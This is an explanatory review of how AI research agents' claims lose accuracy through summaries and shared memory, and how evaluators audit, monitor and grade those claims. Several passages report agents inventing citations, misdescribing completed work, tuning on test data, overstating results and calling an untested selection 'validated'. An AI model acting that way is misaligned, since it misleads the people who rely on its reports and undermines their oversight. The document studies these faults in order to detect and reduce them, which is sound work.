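*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how an agent can turn a tentative remark into a flat assertion when it summarises a rollout. An agent working from that summary has no sign that the statement is uncertain, and it can't recheck the statement because the summary no longer contains its source. Attaching a confidence score helps only partly. *LProp* (2026) points out that the next agent can't tell from the score which alternatives were still open.

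A summary of a summary loses more information than a summary of the original record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of handoffs in which agents had to work something out from evidence and pass it on. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the original record.

The shared record then spreads the statement to other rollouts. According to Ding and colleagues, an agent that acts on a stored fact is in effect claiming that the fact is still true and was properly derived. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), agents that relied only on shared memory almost always repeated a false belief if nothing contradicted it. When an agent writes such a belief back in its own words, the record appears to hold a second source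 for what is really the same one.

An error may go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its symptom. In one set of runs, the median was 5 steps for invented facts and 8.5 for misread observations, although the second figure comes from only ten cases. Since all 95 runs failed, the study can't show how often agents catch an error in time.

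An agent that catches an error should also withdraw everything derived from it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined two scientific discovery systems and found that neither had been shown to carry a retraction through to later findings derived from the retracted one.

At the end of a run, the system combines its results into conclusions. Kosmos was least accurate on this kind of statement. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that agents often oversimplify at this stage and write conclusions that the cited evidence does not support.

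### A worked example

In the protein P example, the 12% rise on diet B (p = 0.03) came from one of 60 comparisons. Suppose six of the 60 proteins really respond to the diet, and each comparison has a 50% chance of detecting a real response. On average, three real responses will be significant, along with 2.7 false positives (54 × 0.05), so a significant result has about a 53% chance (3/5.7) of being real.

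The shared record keeps only the rise in protein P. In the next cycle, three tasks take the rise for granted and look for its cause, its effect on the liver and its relation to body weight. The final report joins their results into one explanation of how diet B harms the liver. If each of the three results is right 90% of the time when the rise is real, the chance that the whole explanation holds is:

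0.53 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.38

An agent that treats the rise as settled would leave out the 0.53 and arrive at 73%.

The number of wrong claims grows too. If eight of the report's 25 claims depend on the rise, all eight are wrong if the rise is false. The expected number of wrong claims from this source is 0.47 × 8, or about 3.8, compared with 0.47 if the agent had reported only the protein result.

The report may also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the three later summaries repeat that diet B raises protein P, the report can cite four notebooks for it. Under the assumptions above, a significant result is ten times as likely when a response is real as when it is not, so one such result raises the odds that the response is real from 1:9 to 10:9. Significant results from four independent experiments would raise them to 10,000:9, but three restatements of the first result leave them at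 10:9.

### Are longer runs less accurate?

Errors do not have to accumulate, because later tasks can also expose earlier mistakes. Suppose each result builds on the previous one. At every step, the agent makes a new error with probability q, and it corrects an inherited error with probability c. After many steps, the share of wrong results approaches:

q / (1 − (1 − c)(1 − q))

If q is 5% and the agent never corrects anything, 40% of results are wrong after ten steps, and eventually all of them are. If it corrects a quarter of inherited errors at each step, the share of wrong results levels off at about 17%. Whether longer runs are less accurate therefore depends on how often the agent corrects its own errors, which has to be measured.

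The published figures for Kosmos don't show whether accuracy changes over a run. The 79.4% accuracy figure pools three finished reports, with no breakdown by cycle. Mitchener and colleagues did have academic groups assess the findings after 5, 10 and 20 cycles, and report that the number of valuable findings grew linearly, but the groups judged the findings' value rather than their correctness.

The groups' estimates of how long the findings would have taken them grew more slowly. They estimated 6.14 months for the findings from 20 cycles, roughly double their estimate for five cycles. That averages about 0.6 months per cycle for the first five cycles and about 0.2 months per cycle for the next 15.

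Edison warns about spurious correlations in longer runs, and its team preferred an earlier set of Alzheimer's discoveries. Both suggest that more cycles can make results worse, but neither measures accuracy. Edison could group its 102 graded statements by the cycle of the rollout they cite, but the sample is small. With 34 statements in each third of the run, the difference in accuracy between the first and last thirds would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way.

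The best available data come from the 135 agent-written papers in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the papers that passed the integrity check came from runs with a median length of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed. They then fitted this model:

integrity score = β₀ + β₁ × log(hours) + agent effect + task effect + error

The integrity score is the percentage of integrity criteria a paper passed. The agent effect gives each agent its own baseline, so the model compares an agent's long runs with that agent's short runs. The task effect gives each research problem its own baseline in the same way.

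| Controls | β₁ (standard error) | p | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.21 (1.28) | < 0.001 | 11% |
| Agent | −0.33 (0.99) | 0.74 | 61% |
| Agent and task | −0.61 (1.12) | 0.59 | 77% |

Assuming natural logarithms, doubling the length of a run is associated with a 3.6-point lower score without controls, but only a 0.4-point lower score with both controls. Most of the raw relationship comes from differences between agents. GPT-6 Astra typically finished in 1.3 hours and passed 97.8% of the criteria, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 19.5 hours and passed 64.6%. Agents with similar run times could still score very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 typically took 5.3 hours and scored 90.4%, while Opus 4.8 took 4.8 hours and scored 65.3%.

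The regression does not fully support Alfaqeeh and colleagues' conclusion that integrity is a property of the agent and not a by-product of how long it ran. With both controls, the 95% confidence interval for a run ten times as long is from about 6.5 points lower to 3.7 points higher, so longer runs could still do moderate harm.

Nobody assigned the run lengths, either. An agent may run longer because the problem is going badly or because it is checking its work carefully, and these would bias the estimate in opposite directions. Controlling for the agent can also hide a real effect of run length. If some agents do worse because they usually run for many hours and long runs leave a messy record, that harm will appear in the model as a difference between agents rather than an effect of run length.

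A run's length in hours is also a poor measure of how many handoffs it contains, since a single simulation can run all night without producing a summary. Researchers could randomly assign otherwise identical runs to stop after 5, 10 or 20 cycles and have experts grade statements from each report.

### Keeping weak claims provisional

A simple way to preserve a caveat is to give it its own field in the shared record. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a team of AI research agents that stores each finding as an observed result, a proposed interpretation, the tested conditions, the remaining uncertainty and links to supporting records. In this format, the entry for protein P would list "old mice only" under conditions and "one of 60 comparisons" under uncertainty.

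*Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested a system that also uses such records to decide what to do next. StatefulDiscovery keeps a main hypothesis alongside alternatives and plans checks for artefacts and robustness. After each round of analysis, it records how well the evidence supports each hypothesis and what is still missing. In one example, dyslexic readers seemed to lose more accuracy than other readers when reading faster. The effect was significant, but a check that resampled the data was inconclusive, so the system kept the claim cautious.

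The test used 40 datasets from fields including biology and social science. Chen and colleagues removed the original research questions and gave each system up to 40 code executions to find claims that the data supported. A language model scored every claim from 1 to 5 for support (how well the analysis output backs it) and for value (how much it adds to a basic first analysis). Claims that scored at least 4 on both counted as high-quality.

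| System | Support | Value | Claims | High-quality claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 4.78 | 1.44 | 351 | 16 (4.6%) |
| Plain coding agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 381 | 47 (12.3%) |
| SAGA | 3.80 | 2.66 | 250 | 52 (20.8%) |
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 261 | 64 (24.5%) |
| StatefulDiscovery without saved records | 3.11 | 3.27 | 184 | 24 (13.0%) |

OpenEvolve improves analysis programs by trial and selection, and SAGA also revises its own goals. StatefulDiscovery produced the largest number of high-quality claims, and the judging model preferred its set of claims to the plain agent's on 25 of 40 datasets, with six ties. But its claims were less well supported on average, so the gain is in value and preference, not accuracy.

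There is a tradeoff between how well supported a system's claims are and how much interpretation they contain, and a system can raise its accuracy by making claims with little content. OpenEvolve had the best support but the least valuable claims, and 74 of its 351 claims only described file formats or what data were available.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that saved records help. In that version, the system did the same reasoning but kept its notes only in the running conversation. Support fell by 0.65 points, while value rose slightly. Saved records thus seem to restrain a system that makes ambitious claims, but its claims are still less well supported than a plain agent's modest ones.

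The judging model scored support by comparing each claim with the output of the analysis, so a claim based on wrongly joined tables could still score 5. Two human experts also scored a sample of 120 claims for support, and the model's score was within one point of their average on 86% of them. StatefulDiscovery cost $0.55 per dataset, compared with $0.22 for the plain agent.

### Auditing during the run

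In Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, an independent auditor intervenes before the report is finished. It makes five checks:

- whether the current goal still serves the original question
- whether the plan addresses that goal
- whether the agent carried out the plan
- whether the evidence supports the claims
- whether observations, hypotheses and conclusions remain distinct

The auditor can let the run continue, ask for a missing test, change the plan or the goal, reject a claim, return to an earlier stage or call in a person. The system labels claims as tentative, validated or rejected. It also periodically rebuilds its current understanding from the stored evidence, which avoids the repeated summarising that caused most of the loss in the handoff experiment.

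Fei and colleagues ran the system for several weeks on copper-zinc alloys, which are used as catalysts, to find out whether molecules on the surface draw zinc towards it. A quick approximate model of 171 configurations suggested that most molecules made little difference. Slower quantum calculations later showed that the molecules pushed zinc away from the surface in 14 of 17 cases, so the system dropped the first result. If it had stored that result as settled, later tasks would have started from a false premise.

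The auditor's main success concerned formate, one of these molecules. The draft paper claimed that the shape of the crystal surface reversed formate's effect, because the energy change was −0.43 electronvolts on a flat surface (drawing zinc up) and +0.14 on a stepped one (pushing it down). The auditor noticed that formate covered 19% of the flat surface but only 8% of the stepped one. New calculations gave these values:

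| Surface | Coverage | Energy change (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6% | −0.65 |
| Flat | 13% | −0.11 |
| Flat | 19% | −0.43 |
| Stepped | 4% | −0.12 |
| Stepped | 8% | +0.14 |

The original claim was too simple, because formate at low coverage draws zinc up on both surfaces. The corrected claim is that surface shape determines the coverage at which the effect reverses. That is still too strong for five data points, because the flat surface showed no reversal.

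Labeling the claim tentative was not enough to prevent the mistake. An earlier snapshot of the record includes that label and the question of whether coverage could explain the claim, yet the claim became the draft's central result. The correction also depended on a person, who approved moving computing time to the new calculations. People intervened 16 times during the project.

The measured gains are in catching errors, not in the accuracy of final statements. On eight test cases, the full system passed all four sound cases and caught all four flawed ones. A language model without tools passed none of the sound cases and caught two of the flawed ones. This comparison shows the benefit of the whole system, including its ability to recompute results, so it does not isolate the benefit of auditing during the run.

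In a separate test, giving the auditor lessons from past failures raised the number of flaws it caught from 10 to 15 out of 16. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Fei and colleagues did not repeat the full project or test the system with each component removed in turn.

### Flagging violations as they occur

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for violations of research integrity, such as inventing citations, tuning a method on test data or misdescribing completed work. The detector found 3,964 violations in the logs of 300 agent runs on mathematics and machine-learning tasks, and 299 of the runs had at least one. Misdescribed work and overstated results or contributions made up 58% of the violations. On 60 other runs that experts had labelled, the detector had 87% precision and 83% recall.

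The live version reads the log as it grows and sends the agent feedback at the next opportunity. When the agent tries to finish, the system keeps the session open, reviews the remaining steps and asks for corrections. Siow and colleagues repeated 60 of the runs with this monitoring. The average number of violations left at the end of a run fell 37%, from 14.9 to 9.4. The total fell by 328, and invented citations, misrepresented citations and misdescribed work accounted for 198 of that drop.

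This is closer to a gain in accuracy than a preference score is, because many of these violations are false statements. But others, such as exceeding a computing limit, may not make any statement false. The count also doesn't measure what share of a report's statements are right, since a report with fewer claims has fewer chances for a violation.

The improvement may also be somewhat smaller than 37%. The detector that counted the violations uses the same model for its first pass as the live monitor, so the two probably miss similar violations. At 83% recall, the detector would miss about three violations per run. If monitoring fixed none of these, the real reduction would be about 31%.

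Siow and colleagues examined the eight pairs in which the monitored run ended with more violations than the original. Of the 67 violations left in those monitored runs, the monitor had missed 85%. It had caught another 10%, but the session ended before the feedback arrived. Agents had only partly repaired the rest. Some violations can be found only by reading the complete log, so live monitoring doesn't replace an audit at the end.

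### Signs of a carried-over error

A reader can compare the first and last mentions of each important result. If "in old mice" appears in the results section but not in the conclusion, the agent may have lost the condition in a summary. The reader can also count the original analyses behind a conclusion rather than the notebooks it links to. Four notebooks provide little support if three of them took the result from the first.

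An agent can change a result after validating it and still call it validated. In one run that Siow and colleagues describe, an agent combined several image-recognition models and tested its choice on 40 random resamples of the data. It then added another model without repeating the test. The agent reported that the core models had appeared in more than 90% of resamples and called the selection validated. Only one model had appeared that often. Two others had appeared in 63% and 55% of resamples, and the new one had never been tested. A reader should check that a validation covers the same models, data and settings as the final result.

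Comparisons across rollouts need similar care. The two formate results differed in coverage as well as surface, which a reader could have noticed from the conditions listed beside them. A number can also be reported under the wrong condition. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a paper that reported an error of 0.144 for one version of a method, although the files gave that value for a different version.

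Text left over from an earlier plan is another warning sign. The copper–zinc paper refers to a "companion study", which sounds like independent support but was the system's own earlier draft, from when it had split the project into two papers. References to missing sections, old sample sizes or unexplained names may also come from earlier drafts or plans.

Strong wording should be checked against the list of experiments. If a statement says "confirmed", the list should include a separate test, and if it says "because", the list should include an analysis that isolates the cause. In another run that Siow and colleagues describe, an agent called its text-generation method the most efficient of its kind at reusing stored computations, although it had no comparable measurement for some of the competing methods.

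If any of these signs appear, the best result to check first is the earliest one that many claims depend on. Repeating the protein P comparison takes an expert two hours and tests the basis of eight claims, whereas checking only the last notebook in the chain could miss the original mistake.

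## Giving each claim a verdict and reporting the result

After the checks, an evaluator may have an expert's grade for one claim, a null model for another and only an AI auditor's flag for a third. To turn these into an accuracy figure, the evaluator has to give every claim one of three verdicts: supported, uncertain or false. Published studies use other labels, and their verdicts measure different things.

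### Why the published percentages don't compare

| Study | What received a verdict | Verdicts | Question | Share with the best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchener and colleagues | Kosmos statements | Supported, refuted, unsure | Does an expert's own work back the statement? | 79.4% |
| Nusrat and Nusrat | Kosmos hypotheses | Supported, refuted, inconclusive | Is the effect stronger than chance would produce? | 1 of 4 |
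| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Numbers in agents' papers | Certified, unattributed, untraced | Do the agent's files give this value for this quantity? | About 23% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claims in published cancer papers | Reproduced, close, not reproduced | Does a new analysis return the published result? | 77.4% |

The claim that diet B raises protein P by 12% could get a different verdict in each row. If the notebook stores 12% under protein P's name, the number checker could certify it. An expert who leaves out one outlying mouse and finds a significant rise of 11% would mark the claim "supported" under Edison's rubric. SEER-Repro's rules would rate the claim only "close", because 11% is off by 8.3% of the published value. If 5 of the other 59 proteins (8.5%) differ between the diets by at least as much as protein P, an auditor with a 5% threshold would probably call the result inconclusive.

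All four verdicts would be correct. A report containing only such claims would score 100% on the first two checks and 0% on the others.

The studies also define "false" differently. The number checker has no "false" verdict. In SEER-Repro, "not reproduced" includes claims whose results the agent's report omitted or stated ambiguously. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) counts a claim as refuted if the evidence contradicts it or if a thorough search finds nothing to support it.

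That definition suits claims about scientific consensus, since a real consensus would appear in the literature. It would work badly for a discovery system, because no papers support a new finding yet, so the most original claims in a report would count as false. It is safer to reserve "false" for claims that the evidence contradicts.

The boundaries of the "uncertain" verdict matter just as much. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 36 claims from published Alzheimer's studies, with patient data for checking them. Each model judged every claim three times and matched the experts' reference verdict in 79 of 108 judgements (73.1%). Neither model called a claim supported when the reference verdict was contradicted, or the reverse. Every disagreement was about whether the evidence justified a definite verdict.

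The two models had the same score but tended to err in opposite directions. Opus 5.5 was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times, while Astra was too certain 7 times and too cautious 22 times. Their code reproduced the reported numbers in every run, so unrepeatable calculations do not explain the disagreements. An evaluator therefore needs a written rule for when to mark a claim uncertain, and needs to record the reason.

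### What makes a claim uncertain

Some claims are too vague to check. *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news reporting, gives as an example the claim that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether the evidence covers "most" states. In *NewsBench*, experts' agreement on verifying claims, corrected for chance, was only 0.39.

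The evaluator should write down each plausible reading of a vague claim and have an expert grade them all. If every reading gets the same verdict, the vagueness doesn't affect the result. Otherwise, the original wording stays uncertain, and the evaluator records the verdict on each reading in a note.

An expert may also be unsure because the analysis is unfamiliar. Edison's "unsure" included this case, although a grader's lack of skill is no evidence about the claim. Someone with the right skill should grade the claim instead. If nobody can, it should stay in the total as "uncertain, not checked". Agents may make more mistakes with unusual methods, so dropping those claims could make the report look more accurate than it is.

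A claim can also be uncertain because records are missing. Unavailable data caused about half of the failures in SEER-Repro, but the files behind a new agent report should still exist. The evaluator can ask for them, or rerun the rollout and save its output. If neither works, the claim is uncertain, and the evaluator should note in the accuracy statement that the system failed to keep the record.

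A check with too little data may be unable to detect a real effect. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful rule for this, followed by an AI agent that measures quantum devices. The agent counts a feature as absent only if the measurement could have detected it. In one test, the agent had to determine how the layers in a piece of graphene were stacked. One expected signal did not appear, but the measured range would have covered at most one of its oscillations, so the agent recorded it as unresolved. A finer measurement later revealed the signal.

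In another test, the agent concluded that a device was not a superconductor after searching only part of the available range. It found the superconductivity after a person pointed out the gap. Before calling a claim false, an evaluator should ask what the check could have found. The p53 claim in the radiation-biology audit involves only four cell lines, so it has to stay uncertain until somebody collects more data.

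Two checks of the same claim may give different verdicts. The evaluator should first confirm that both checks tested the same thing, because a number can be traceable and still fail to reproduce. If they did, the graders may differ in strictness. When a second expert regraded 145 items from HERA's work as correct, partly correct or wrong, only 65% of the grades matched the first expert's. Most of the disagreement came from the second expert being more lenient, and about 80% of the differences were between adjacent grades. A clearer rule for borderline cases would probably remove many of these differences, and a third expert who reads both explanations can decide the rest.

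*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested a procedure that takes less expert time, in which evaluators accept a verdict when all the automated readers agree and send the other cases to experts. The readers agreed on 34 of 60 cases and matched the experts on 88% of those. This roughly halves the experts' reading, but about one in eight of the accepted verdicts is wrong. The procedure is reasonable for sorting claims but poor for measuring accuracy. Individual readers' estimates of the share of reports that had relied on invalid evidence ranged from 30% to 72%, while the experts' figure was 45%.

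When an expert and an AI judge disagree about a claim, the expert's verdict should not always stand. In *NewsBench*, fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

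### A rule for numerical effects

For a claim about the size of an effect, a simple rule can replace much of this judgement. Before anyone sees the results, a scientist in the field sets δ, the smallest effect that matters. The person checking the claim then estimates the effect and its 95% confidence interval, which runs from L to U. A claimed increase is:

- supported if L > δ
- false if U < δ
- uncertain if δ lies between L and U

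Suppose a rise of less than 5% in a blood protein has no practical importance, so δ is 5%. Three invented results from the mouse study would get these verdicts:

| Protein | Rise on diet B | 95% interval | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 14% | 8% to 20% | < 0.001 | Supported |
| P | 12% | 1% to 23% | 0.03 | Uncertain |
| S | 2% | 0.5% to 3.5% | 0.009 | False |

All three results are statistically significant, but only the rise in protein R is clearly large enough to matter. Protein P's true rise could be as low as 1% or as high as 23%. Protein S has a smaller p-value than protein P, yet its whole interval is below 5%.

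"False" here applies to the claim that diet B raises protein S by an amount that matters. If the claim is only that protein S rises by 2%, the evaluator should describe it as accurate but unimportant. The evaluator should therefore always state the threshold with the verdict.

The choice of δ can decide the outcome. At 10%, the claim about protein R would become uncertain, and at zero all three claims would pass. An evaluator who sets δ after seeing the intervals can get almost any score, so δ has to be set beforehand.

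The interval must also account for how many comparisons the agent searched. If the agent picked protein R as the most striking of 60 comparisons, a Bonferroni correction widens its interval to about 4% to 24%, and the claim becomes uncertain. If protein R were named beforehand and tested on new data, the ordinary interval would be fair.

A claim of no effect needs a different version of the rule. The claim is supported if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ, false if the whole interval lies outside that range, and uncertain otherwise. The data support the claim that diet B makes no important difference to protein S. The same claim is uncertain for a protein whose interval runs from −10% to 12%, even though that protein's change is not statistically significant.

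The rule could have helped with two of the Alzheimer's claims that Zhong and colleagues describe. In one, 6 of 36 people with two warning signs of the disease developed dementia, compared with 2 of more than 340 people with neither. Astra called the claim undetermined in all three runs because there were so few cases, although its own interval showed a higher risk. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two risks runs from about 6 to 135, so the claim would count as supported even if δ were set at a tripling of the risk.

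In the other case, an association appeared in only 68% of 2,000 random resamples of the participants. Opus 5.5 labeled it supported in all three runs. In one run, its own interval included zero, so under the rule the interval could not support the claimed increase. Opus 5.5 gave more weight to the 94% of its alternative analyses that were significant, but those analyses all used the same participants and so were not separate evidence.

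The rule accounts only for chance error. If the agent joined two tables wrongly, the interval may be narrow and centred on the wrong value. The evaluator should trace the number and redo the analysis before applying the rule.

### Verdicts for interpretations

The interpretation that diet B causes early liver inflammation has no confidence interval, so the evaluator must judge it by the results behind it and the reasoning that connects them. The evaluator can list every result the interpretation needs and give each one a verdict. The interpretation is supported only if all of these results are supported, it follows from them, and the evidence rules out the obvious alternatives. It is false if the evidence contradicts it, and uncertain otherwise.

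Because the rise in protein P is uncertain, this evidence can't support the inflammation claim, even if the inference is reasonable. The claim could still have passed under Edison's rubric for interpretations.

Evaluators should grade the conclusion and the argument for it separately, because grading only the conclusion can miss errors in the evidence. In one of the graphene tests, an agent without most of HERA's written guidance named the same stacking order as the expert, but two of its four lines of evidence were wrong.

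Graders also need to check how strongly each conclusion is worded. HERA's guidance requires the agent to state each conclusion at one of five levels: decisive, strong, weak, consistent-with or uninformative. It ties particular observations to particular levels, and the agent may not rely on words such as "suggests" and "indicates" to make a claim. With such a scale, a grader can mark a conclusion as right but too strongly worded, a common fault in Kosmos's reports.

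### How uncertain claims change the headline figure

Suppose an evaluator checks 100 claims and finds 60 supported, 15 false and 25 uncertain. The same verdicts give three different percentages:

| Treatment of uncertain claims | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60 / (60 + 15) | 80% |
| Count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Count them as correct | (60 + 25) / 100 | 85% |

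If the definite verdicts are right, between 60% and 85% of the claims are true. The 80% figure is a good estimate only if uncertain claims are true as often as the others, which there is usually no reason to expect. In the study of number tracing, for example, 57% to 72% of the uncertified numbers were traceable. If uncertain claims were true at those rates, accuracy would be 74% to 78%.

A headline should therefore give the range from 60% to 85%, which the evaluator can narrow by resolving more of the uncertain claims. For the number checker alone, which never marks a claim as false, the range would be about 23% to 100%.

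The published Kosmos score has no such range because Edison changed its "unsure" answers to definite ones. Each supported statement that was first rated "unsure" would lower the strict figure by about one percentage point. If there were ten, 71 of 102 statements (69.6%) would have been supported as originally worded, compared with the published 79.4%.

### A model accuracy statement

A short statement can give readers what they need to judge the percentage. Here is one for an invented run:

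> One run of system X on 3 November 2026 produced four reports with 310 statements. Nobody had run the system on this dataset before. An outside evaluator used a published rule to split the reports into statements and drew 100 at random. Of these, 60 were supported, 15 false and 25 uncertain, so accuracy is between 60% and 85%, or between 52% and 91% allowing for sampling error. Data analysis had 38 supported, 6 false and 11 uncertain statements; literature had 16, 4 and 5; and interpretation had 6, 5 and 9. Of the uncertain statements, 12 had too little data, six were vague, four lacked records, and the graders disagreed on three. The graders were four biologists with no ties to the developer. They saw the data and the reports while grading, but saw the code only after recording their verdicts. A fifth biologist regraded 25 statements and gave the same verdict on 20 (kappa 0.64). The run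 included 1,900 statistical tests, of which the reports mention 140.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each assign the three verdicts at random in the proportions 60, 15 and 25% will agree 0.60² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 44.5% of the time. If two real graders use the verdicts in those proportions and agree on 80% of statements, their kappa is (0.80 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445), or 0.64. Graders who revise their verdicts after discussing them should publish kappa from before and after the revision, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues did when revising four labels raised it from 0.75 to 0.89.

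Disclosure also lets readers spot weaknesses that they can't see from the percentage alone. Gomez and colleagues committed in advance to publishing every session of their main trial, so they could not pick the best ones afterwards. They also shuffled the claims so that the graders could not tell which session each came from. But their list of contributions shows that the main grader helped write HERA's guidance and the second grader was also a co-author. Shuffling reduces the risk that graders treat some sessions more favourably than others, but it does not make the graders independent.

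For the published evaluation of Kosmos, the same statement has many gaps:

| Item | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of reports | Three "representative" reports | Their names, the reason for choosing them, any human intervention in the runs |
| Choice of statements | A random sample, 102 in total | The number of statements in the reports, the rules for splitting and sampling |
| Counts by type and verdict | 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 supported, inferred from the percentages | The number of "unsure" answers, their causes, the verdicts before clarification |
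| Graders | Expert scientists | Their number, names and ties to Edison |
| What graders saw | Data, report and statements, but not the code or cited papers | Whether they knew the purpose of the evaluation beyond their instructions |
| Agreement between graders | Nothing | A second set of grades |
| Margin of error | None stated; 71 to 86% if statements are independent, wider if they are not | The score for each report |
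| Analyses not reported | Averages of 166 data-analysis and 36 literature rollouts per run | The number of tests in these three runs, the rollouts left out, any earlier runs on the same data |

Edison could probably fill most of these gaps from its own records, including the original "unsure" answers and the score for each report. Agreement between graders is the main exception. Unless Edison had some statements graded twice and did not publish the results, a second group of experts would have to grade statements again to measure it.
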